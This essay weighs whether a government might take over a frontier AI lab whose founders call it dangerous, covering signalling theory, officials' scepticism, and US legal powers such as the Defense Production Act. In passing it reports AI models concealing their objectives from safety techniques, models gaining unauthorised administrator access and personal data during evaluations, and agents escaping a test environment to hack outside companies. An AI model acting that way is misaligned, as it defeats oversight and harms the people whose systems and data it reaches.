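# Why a government might not take over a private AI project that its own founders call dangerous

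## What a takeover would be, and why the founders' warnings seem to call for one

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Most frontier labs are American. These three are private in that investors own them rather than the state, though Anthropic's shares have traded on the stock market since November 2026. Schneier and Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, trace OpenAI and Anthropic to developers who feared that companies like Google and Meta would steer AI towards harmful and perhaps catastrophic outcomes. The founders promised to build it more responsibly themselves.

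They still say that AI could be catastrophic, even as they build it. The United States has often put the state in charge of other technologies of great strategic importance. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* relays a comparison by Fortune's AI editor with the space race and the Manhattan Project, both of which the government paid for and largely directed. No government has done the same with a frontier lab, although much of the argument for doing so comes from the people who run the labs.

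### What the founders say

Anthropic gave its longest warnings to investors in its S-1, published on 26 October 2026. A US company must file this form before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its statement that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic said this concern exists within its own organisation. It also said its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. This may make it harder for the company to measure alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its makers intend. Anthropic doubted that any single insurer, or possibly even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

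Some of this had already happened on a small scale. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

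A prospectus is an imperfect guide to what a company believes, because securities law requires it to list risks, and lawyers tend to make the list long since an omission can bring a lawsuit. Even allowing for this, Anthropic's list is long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly, and thought the company was playing down the danger to sound normal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of its founders, has been blunter elsewhere, and according to Nolan puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

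Someone with that estimate might still build AI because, as Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the size of the risk depends on the choices of the builders and of the societies that govern them. A careful company near the front can lead its rivals to adopt better practices, partly because recruits prefer to work there and the rivals notice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

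A government could agree with all of that and still conclude, as Amodei does not, that if the danger depends on who makes the choices, perhaps the state should make them.

### What the founders ask for

Their requests became more specific during 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let labs around the world pause together, which no other frontier lab had openly done. It also disclosed then that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

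A week later, employees of companies that build frontier models published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary. They did not specify when the tools should be used. OpenAI backed the idea in a statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and hoped to contribute to work that the US government would lead.

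By September, Amodei was calling on companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The November sequel is a five-part outline for a law.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) sets out the proposed rules. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using a new one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test each model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, among other threats to national security. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its training, internal use or release. Under the third part of the proposal, independent evaluators would work inside each lab with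 roughly the same access as an employee.

The last two parts concern speed. Amodei wants a limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement. One way to set it would be a waiting period before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later models. The other part is legislation to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

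Amodei does not mean these rules to replace the existing ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's arguments that individual states should stay free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not shield a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness. To keep China from catching up in the meantime, Amodei would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment and tighten security around model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model.

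Anthropic has taken some steps alone. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier-advancing model for research on the next ones. But Amodei says self-regulation cannot be the whole answer, because a single company that defects is enough to put the public at risk. This is an argument for a law that binds every company, including Anthropic's competitors.

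None of these proposals would hand a lab to the state. The founders ask for rules, inspection and delay, and the companies would keep building AI throughout. Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because the world would forgo its benefits and authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. The power to block a model is the closest of these proposals to a takeover. It would let officials stop a model but not tell a company what to build, and Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent them from blocking models arbitrarily or in secret.

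Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has come closer to the idea than Amodei. Early in 2026 he mused in public, without proposing it, that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. According to Slashdot, Altman said he had long thought a government project might be better. He also said that it did not look very likely on the current trajectory, and that a close partnership between governments and the companies was very important.

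### Ownership and control

In this debate, people use "nationalisation" loosely, for anything from buying shares in a company to putting informal pressure on it. Here, a takeover means that a government gains the final say over what a private project builds and releases. Companies now claim that say for themselves. When a developer asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether the company's government contracts would compel it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI, she said no: "We control which models we deploy."

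A government could take control by buying or seizing the company. This is nationalisation proper, in which ownership passes to the state. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, gives the simplest version. A company has 100 million shares, each worth $2. The government takes them all, pays the shareholders $200 million, and controls the company.

A government could also use direction by command, in which the owners keep their shares but officials decide what the company makes and for whom. In the United States, the law usually proposed for this is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Defense Department threatened to use it against Anthropic early in 2026, in a dispute over the military use of Claude.

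Soft nationalisation is harder to date, because state control builds up gradually while the companies stay privately owned. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum, and focuses on who has custody of the systems, authority over releases, control of access and "ultimate decision rights". A takeover occurs when those decision rights pass to the state. Until then, the state has only lesser controls, such as safety tests, release delays, export rules, contracts and minority shareholdings. A government could accumulate many of these without ever taking over a lab, or could take one over without ever making a clear decision to do so.

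A government can have ownership or control of a company without having both. The Trump administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, but Intel's managers still run the company. A government that bought ordinary shares in Anthropic might have even less influence, because the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1.

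In June 2026, by contrast, the government exercised control without ownership when it directed Anthropic to temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, a model the company had released to the public. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic said the government believed it had learnt of a way round the model's safeguards. For a while, officials decided who could use a model that its developer had judged ready for release. This fell well short of a takeover because the control was temporary and covered only one product. It was still closer than the Intel stake to what the founders' warnings are about, because owning every share in a lab would do nothing about the danger if the state did not control what the lab's researchers trained.

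### The argument from warning to takeover

The inference from "this could kill everyone" to "the government should have it" feels almost automatic. The Cairo Review comes close to making it. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026 because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Once a lab does that, the article argues, it "has already conceded the central premise behind state control". Perhaps so, but a central premise is still only one premise. For a government to take over a lab because of its founders' warnings, seven things have to hold:

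1. Officials believe that the danger is large and near.
2. They have the legal power to take over the project.
3. They can pay for it.
4. They can run the project, or stop it safely.
5. State control would reduce the danger.
6. No lesser control would do.
7. Acting serves the people who must decide.

A single false premise is enough to prevent a takeover. For the fifth and sixth, though, the outcome depends on what officials believe, even if they are wrong. They could seize a lab because they wrongly believe it would be safer in their hands, or leave it alone because they wrongly believe testing is enough.

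A takeover could remain unlikely even if every step towards it looked probable, because all seven premises must hold. If each had a four-in-five chance of holding, independently of the others, all seven would hold only about 21% of the time. This figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the real premises are not independent. One frightening incident could convince officials, free up money and change what voters reward within the same month. That dependence makes a takeover more likely than it would be if the premises were independent.

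The founders' warnings mostly support the first premise, and only if officials trust the founders. Their plan for testing and waiting periods counts against the sixth premise, because it is based on the assumption that these measures could work.

A government might also take over a lab for reasons unrelated to the warnings. Schneier and Sanders want the United States to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the financial markets reject them, and run them as public laboratories. Armed forces that came to depend on frontier models might demand assured access to them.

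The best-known forecast of a state project rests on military reasons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would never leave superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to a start-up. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, chiefly because of the military stakes, the race with China and the ease with which spies could steal model weights. He did not insist that the government own the labs, which might work for it much as defence contractors do. That would still be a takeover by command if officials had the final say.

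In December 2026 no such project exists. According to the Cairo Review, the United States is not close to formal nationalisation, but soft nationalisation is already under way, which is at least the direction Aschenbrenner predicted. The White House has meanwhile kept to voluntary terms with the industry. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI firms signed an accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the message to the companies as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. None of this refutes Aschenbrenner yet, because his dates run to the end of 2028 and he expected Washington to behave as it did over Covid in early 2020, when it did little for weeks and then spent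 trillions of dollars.

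## Whether officials believe the warning

Officials' belief in the danger is the premise the founders can influence most, but the founders are poorly placed to convince them. An official hears that AI could kill everyone from the head of a company that first sold shares to the public in November. The official might think that the company would stop if the danger were really that great.

A founder's decision to keep building is weak evidence that the founder doesn't believe the warning. In July Axios described the labs as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better for itself by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone held back. A frightened founder may well keep building, reasoning that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone less careful, and a founder who privately thinks the danger is nonsense keeps building too. To tell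 them apart, an official has to look for something the two would do differently.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such a message when the sender knows more but wants a somewhat different outcome.

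Their model fits the founders fairly well. Suppose the danger from AI lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely at the outset. The official wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, and the founder wants them stricter by 0.1, perhaps because strict rules would also hold back competitors. If the official took the founder's number at face value, the founder would add 0.1 to it. The official would learn to subtract 0.1, the founder would add more, and precise numbers would soon mean nothing. If each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal, the founder can credibly send at most two messages, "low" for dangers below 0.3 and "high" for dangers between 0.3 and 1. If the founder wanted the rules stricter by 0.25 or more, the official could learn nothing from what the founder says.

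Actions can be better evidence than words. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers employers who cannot see how able an applicant is. If a degree takes less effort for able people than for others, employers can infer ability from it even if the course taught nothing useful. Employers could infer nothing about ability from a degree that everyone found equally easy.

A warning from founders may do little to change an official's mind, because founders might also warn of a danger that isn't real to attract attention and talent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 5% chance that AI poses a grave danger, and that founders would warn 90% of the time if it did and 60% of the time if it didn't. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 50 would be dangerous, and the official would hear a warning in 45 of those and in 570 of the 950 safe ones. Only 45 of the 615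 worlds with a warning are dangerous, so hearing one raises the official's belief from 5% to about 7%.

Suppose the founders withhold a valuable product, which they would do 60% of the time if the danger were real and 10% if it were not. That happens in 30 of 50 dangerous cases and 95 of 950 safe ones, so the official's estimate of the probability that the danger is real rises to 24%. The official still thinks the danger is probably not real, but a roughly one-in-four chance of catastrophe would justify some expensive precautions.

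### Mythos as a signal

Anthropic did withhold a valuable product. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model with the hacking skills, on 7 April 2026, but gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to strengthen cybersecurity.

Some critics called this marketing. Trent, in *Anthropic's Mythos*, asked whether the restriction was carefully crafted hype, and observed that the technology press finds a model "too dangerous to release" irresistible. Telecomlive's *Claude Mythos overhyped?* quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the industry's claims, as saying "they are planting seeds in the hype garden". But Marcus also called for restraint.

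These critics dispute the example's 10% chance that a lab would withhold a model it doesn't fear. If withholding a model brings free publicity, such a lab might do it quite often. If the chance is 40%, an official who sees a model withheld ends up at 7%, no better informed than by the warning alone.

Anthropic made a specific claim, Trent reports, that Mythos was too good at discovering and exploiting serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It also gave the model to outside organisations that could check this, which makes it hard to believe that Anthropic simply invented the danger as marketing. Their access does not show how much Anthropic lost by restricting the model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, the company released Fable 5, the first model of the same class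 for general use. Nine weeks of lost sales is a real but modest sacrifice in a business that moves this fast.

The restriction probably deserves more weight than an essay and less than the 24% example suggests. It was evidence about hacking, and an official could accept all of it without believing that AI might escape human control. In June, Amodei tried to connect the two concerns, writing that Mythos proves AI models are "tools of global and national strategic consequence" and that serious risks from AI autonomy may not be far behind. Investors could see the first claim as a reason to invest, even if a government read it as a warning.

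Other sacrifices are harder to measure. Amodei's November essay says that at many points Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, but outsiders cannot audit this claim or the six-week training delay that Anthropic announced. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public this year because it had too much safety work to do, although companies postpone share sales for many reasons. A resignation may be clearer evidence of sincerity, because the person who leaves gives up a job and cannot profit much from the publicity. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced one in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

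### How officials have read it

Some politicians treat the alarm as sincere. On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a mandatory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. Politicians can support such measures without trusting the founders much, since they can believe the danger is real and still think the companies should not be the ones to manage it.

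Others hear the warning as sales talk. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now helps lead the president's council of science advisers. In June he complained that chief executives had hyped AI's risks without explaining its benefits. Ma (2026) noted in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Altman and Amodei had by then withdrawn their predictions of massive job losses, just as both were preparing to sell shares. In September Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern is genuine but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing its share offering and boasting of a $30 trillion market.

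The retreat on jobs is consistent with cheap talk, because the message changed with the audience. The warnings about catastrophe did not follow that pattern. Amodei called for a slowdown about six weeks before Anthropic filed to go public, when a founder who cared only about the share price might have kept quiet.

The most damaging reading of the warning is that the founders want rules that would hurt their rivals. Sacks has made this charge for over a year. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means steering public policy towards the interests of the industry it is meant to govern. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according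 to The Decoder.

Sacks repeated the charge against Amodei's November plan for testing, inspection and delay. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He thinks the same costs would crush the many companies that make small custom models for businesses. A $10 million bill for tests and audits would be 0.1% of revenue for a lab that takes in $10 billion, but it would bankrupt a start-up with $5 million.

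In September, President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Vice President Vance was cautious, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, largely deferred to the White House. A takeover would need the support of these officials, or at least the president's, so the first premise, that officials believe the warning, was far from true in the autumn of 2026.

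### How well the capture charge stands up

The best reply to the suspicion that Anthropic designed the plan to injure OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceX is that their leaders agreed with it. Within nine hours of Amodei's September essay, Musk had written "Dario is right", Altman had said that labs need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the direction correct (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk's support is the most telling, because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

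The July letter from more than 1,100 lab employees is also some evidence that the warning is sincere, because a researcher gains less than a chief executive when a rival loses. But *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) noted that co-founders and chief scientists signed it alongside Amodei, so the letter is not independent of the people whose sincerity is in doubt.

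Neither reply fully answers Sacks's argument, which is about big companies versus small ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all big, and could all gain from rules that kept newcomers out. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that they already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated approval process. Berkowitz suggests they might also want to avoid a crackdown on terms set by someone else.

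Amodei's answer addresses small companies. He wrote on X in August that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune (2026). Whether it succeeds depends on which companies the law covers. In October Sacks said that some ideas in a bill written by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He objected to a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a measure of the computing used to train a model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). As computing gets cheaper, ordinary start-ups would cross that threshold. This disagreement is much narrower than the word "capture" suggests, and Congress could settle it by changing the threshold.

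On a podcast in March, quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), Sacks also allowed that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than a wish to keep out competitors, but said the rules would protect big companies regardless. He may be right. But if the founders mean what they say, the bad effects of the law they favour are a reason to write a better one, and the danger they describe remains.

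In September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to prove their sincerity by slowing down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He also told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The two demands are hard to meet together. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so without a waiver each lab might have to slow down alone and, as in a prisoner's dilemma, lose ground to any competitor that did not. Anthropic partly met the dare with its six-week delay, but Sacks still called the plan that came with it regulatory capture. Perhaps six weeks was too short to convince him, or perhaps nothing Anthropic could realistically do would have.

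### What people with less at stake think

An official who distrusts the founders can consult other people. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Some of the industry panellists have a stake in AI, but the panel as a whole has much less to gain or lose from the answer than the founders do.

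The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considers AGI likely this century but does not expect it especially soon. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its forecasts of when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that agreement before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a quarter of the probability falling before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

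Experts also gave AI a 35% chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture by 2040, including an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. Most of them (57.5%) expected its effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. None of these questions were about catastrophe, so an official cannot infer a probability of disaster from the answers.

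The forecasts may also underestimate the pace of progress. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can handle, put Mythos at 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The panel also answered before the summer, when AI advanced faster than many had expected and OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment.

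Anthropic's staff expect much more from AI, and much sooner, than the US public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the staff who responded expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today. Staff may know something the public does not, since they work with models that nobody outside the company has seen, but people who expect AI to transform everything are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic. An official has no easy way to tell how much of the gap comes from inside knowledge and how much from who chooses to work there.

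Some experts accept that AI will be transformative but dispute how quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will hold back AI's effects on society more than any limit on its capabilities. They want a broad set of defences, with much more attention to resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. An official who agreed with them would take AI seriously but would spend money on hospitals, power grids and software repairs before considering who owns the labs.

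The argument that AI will take effect slowly is strongest for benefits and for harms that arrive through ordinary use. A hospital has to buy an AI system, train its staff and change its procedures before the system has much effect. A model that breaks into computers can do harm without anyone adopting it, and this is the kind of danger Amodei has in mind when he talks about months.

### Danger without a date

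Two officials can agree about the size of a danger and disagree completely about what to do this year. Suppose both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. One spreads it evenly over the next 24 years, which comes to about 0.4% a year. The other puts all of it in the next two years, at 5% a year. To the first, a takeover now looks like a huge expense that a later government could decide on with better information. To the second, there may be no later government in a position to decide. (These numbers are invented too, but a panel with a median of 2050 is closer to the first official, and Anthropic's staff are closer to the second.)

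Cheap talk is also worst at conveying timing. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a biased speaker can credibly say that a value is high but cannot credibly give a figure, such as a date. Amodei still gave one when he warned in September that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months, which would be the middle of March 2027. Because he said "could", he would not be proved wrong if that did not happen by then, but officials may well remember the warning as a false alarm.

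The founders' requests have also not always matched the dates they predict for powerful AI. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objected to Amodei's earlier proposal to start with transparency laws and move to stricter rules once there was more evidence. He also thought powerful AI was one or two years away, which left hardly any time for the stricter rules. An official could reasonably have concluded that the modest request was the better guide to what he believed. By November Amodei was asking for the government to have the power to block models, which narrowed the mismatch, but a reader who discounted the first warning has little reason to reconsider it.

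A serious incident may persuade officials when founders cannot, because no company would choose to have one, which makes it hard to dismiss as marketing. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, told the Associated Press in September. That month Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI, prompted by news that the company's AI system had hacked into another AI company on its own.

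## Whether the government has the legal power to order it

An incident of the kind Warner had in mind might convince a president that a frontier lab is too dangerous to leave in private hands. The president would still need a legal power to take it over, and would not gain that power by proving that the company is dangerous.

President Trump has said that the government already has the power to deal with threats from AI. In September, he dismissed the industry's calls for limits and said the country had guardrails in place to regulate and prosecute AI companies, according to KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes him as saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT". Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that he had in mind the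 Defense Production Act (DPA) and existing national security laws, though experts warn that nobody has tried these tools on a frontier model.

Reining in a company is a smaller thing than taking it over. On takeovers, the leading case is one that a president lost.

### Truman and the steel mills

In the spring of 1952 the United States was fighting in Korea, and the steelworkers' union had called a national strike. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the troops. On 8 April, hours before the strike was due to start, he ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The shareholders kept their shares, and Sawyer told the companies' presidents to go on managing the mills on the government's behalf.

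Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress neither approved nor reversed it. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. Two statutes let a president seize property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that Truman had not met them. The Constitution made him commander in chief, but Black thought that keeping a labour dispute from stopping production was a job for lawmakers. Under this reasoning, Truman lacked the power to order the seizure even if he was right about the danger.

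Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about them:

- **Congress has authorised the act.** The president has all of his own power and all that Congress can give him. A court can stop him only if the whole federal government lacks the power.
- **Congress has been silent.** The president has only his own powers, in a "zone of twilight" where he and Congress may share authority. Events tend to decide the outcome.
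- **Congress has opposed the act, openly or by implication.** The president's power is "at its lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

Justice Jackson reasoned that Truman's power to seize the steel mills was at its weakest because Congress had already set rules for when the government could seize property, and Truman had not followed them.

### The same test for a frontier lab

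Suppose a president ordered the commerce secretary to take possession of a frontier lab and decide what it trains and releases. If Congress had authorised such orders, the lab would probably lose a court challenge. The federal government can take private property for public use as long as it pays, so the lab would be limited to narrower objections, such as freedom of speech or the amount paid.

Without a new statute, the president's lawyers would argue that Congress has been silent, since no law deals with the seizure of AI companies. They would add that Jackson expected "the imperatives of events" to count for a lot when Congress is silent. This argument is stronger when the incident is more serious.

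The lab's lawyers would reply that Congress has in effect refused the president this power. The DPA once gave presidents a general power to requisition property for defence, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The president's lawyers could answer that legislators were winding down the Korean War and not making a decision about AI. The lab probably has the stronger argument, because in 1952 the majority counted Congress's choice of other methods against Truman even though no statute expressly forbade his seizure.

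Black also counted it against Truman that Congress had considered a seizure power for labour disputes in 1947 and rejected it. Judges now give rejected proposals less weight than they did then. Even so, if Congress voted down a bill to let the government block or take over dangerous models, a lab's lawyers would cite the vote in the next emergency.

Congress could remove most of the doubt. It could order the purchase of a particular lab, or let the president take control of any lab once officials had found a danger that met the law's definition. Either bill would need a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. Congress can act quickly when it is frightened, as it did when it authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but it has been slow on AI. In February 2026 it had not yet set rules for the military's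 own use of the technology. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) blames that gap for the Pentagon's quarrel with the company.

The Selective Service Act of 1948, one of the two statutes that Truman's lawyers passed over, is still in force. It lets a president order goods for the armed forces and seize the plant of a company that refuses to supply them. But it covers articles and materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for military use (or for the atomic programme), made in a "plant, mine, or other facility". A lab that sells the same models to everyone and rents much of its computing from cloud companies does not easily fit these terms.

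### What the Defense Production Act covers

The Defense Production Act (DPA) comes closest to giving a president standing permission to order a takeover. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes how a law for mobilising industry in wartime became a general tool of economic intervention for presidents of both parties. In October the administration turned to it to raise fuel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

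Title I of the Defense Production Act lets a president require a company to put defence orders ahead of all others, and agencies do this routinely. A president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks the national defence needs. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during Covid. Rozenshtein stresses that these broader powers are largely untested. He cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, who described the allocation power's wording as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching" and found that presidents have barely used the power since Korea.

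Title VII, by contrast, is about gathering information. President Biden used it in an order that made AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and handling of model weights, until the government rescinded the order. The government can learn more about a lab from these reports, but they give it no authority over what the lab builds.

The power best suited to a takeover was in Title II, which let the president requisition equipment, materials and the facilities to make them. This was the other statute that Truman's lawyers passed over, telling the Supreme Court that the Title II procedure for condemning property was too slow for the crisis. Because Congress once put the taking of property in its own title, it is hard to argue that the allocation power in Title I always included it.

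Most of the DPA is also temporary. When the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, those provisions were due to expire in September 2026. By mid-September, Phillips was reporting an expiry date in December. A president who wanted to command a lab in 2027 would therefore need Congress to renew the Act, and Congress could add or remove powers over AI when it did.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) exists to get things made. A president could try to use it to slow a lab down, perhaps by allocating the lab's computers to other work, but this would be a new use of a power that courts have hardly examined. It would be much easier to use the Act to get more AI for the armed forces, and the one serious threat to use it on a lab was made for that purpose.

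### From priority service to the whole company

A court's ruling would depend on what the government demands. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published his analysis in February, the day after the threat. He finds much in the government's favour, although he later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

The Pentagon could order priority access to Claude, which would give it the same service as everyone else, only sooner. Rozenshtein regards the legal power to do this as well established. Anthropic would still make every decision about what to train.

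**The model without its terms of use.** Anthropic's contract barred certain military uses, and the government could demand Claude without those limits. Under the regulations, a company may refuse an order for "an item not supplied" or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic would argue that its limits are part of the product and that it offers nobody Claude without them. The government would answer that the weights are identical and only the contract differs. It could add that the Commerce Department can override the regulations' grounds for refusal, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Charlie Bullock, another specialist on the DPA and AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein leans slightly towards the government because the allocation power is so broad.

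Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some tasks. If officials ordered the company to train those refusals out, they would be asking for something much more like a new product. Some federal agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, believe they can make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily supply. Baker doubts that they can, because he thinks Congress would have had to state such a power clearly. The government could reply that the Defense Production Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item.

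Anthropic would have three further arguments against forced retraining. The first is the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear authorisation from Congress before they let the executive claim a power of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court had just struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, a ruling that Rozenshtein attributes to this doctrine. The government would reply that Congress wrote the DPA to let presidents direct industry. It could also quote Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. Both replies work well for a priority order, but they become less convincing as the demand moves further from goods a company already makes. The tariff ruling also weakens the second reply, because Trump had defended the tariffs as foreign policy too.

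In 2015 and 2016 the FBI asked courts to make Apple help it get into locked iPhones, in one case by writing new software. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. But the FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, an eighteenth-century law that helps courts carry out powers they already have. The DPA expressly lets the president compel companies, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. Rozenshtein still thinks judges might be reluctant to make a company build something at odds with its own product.

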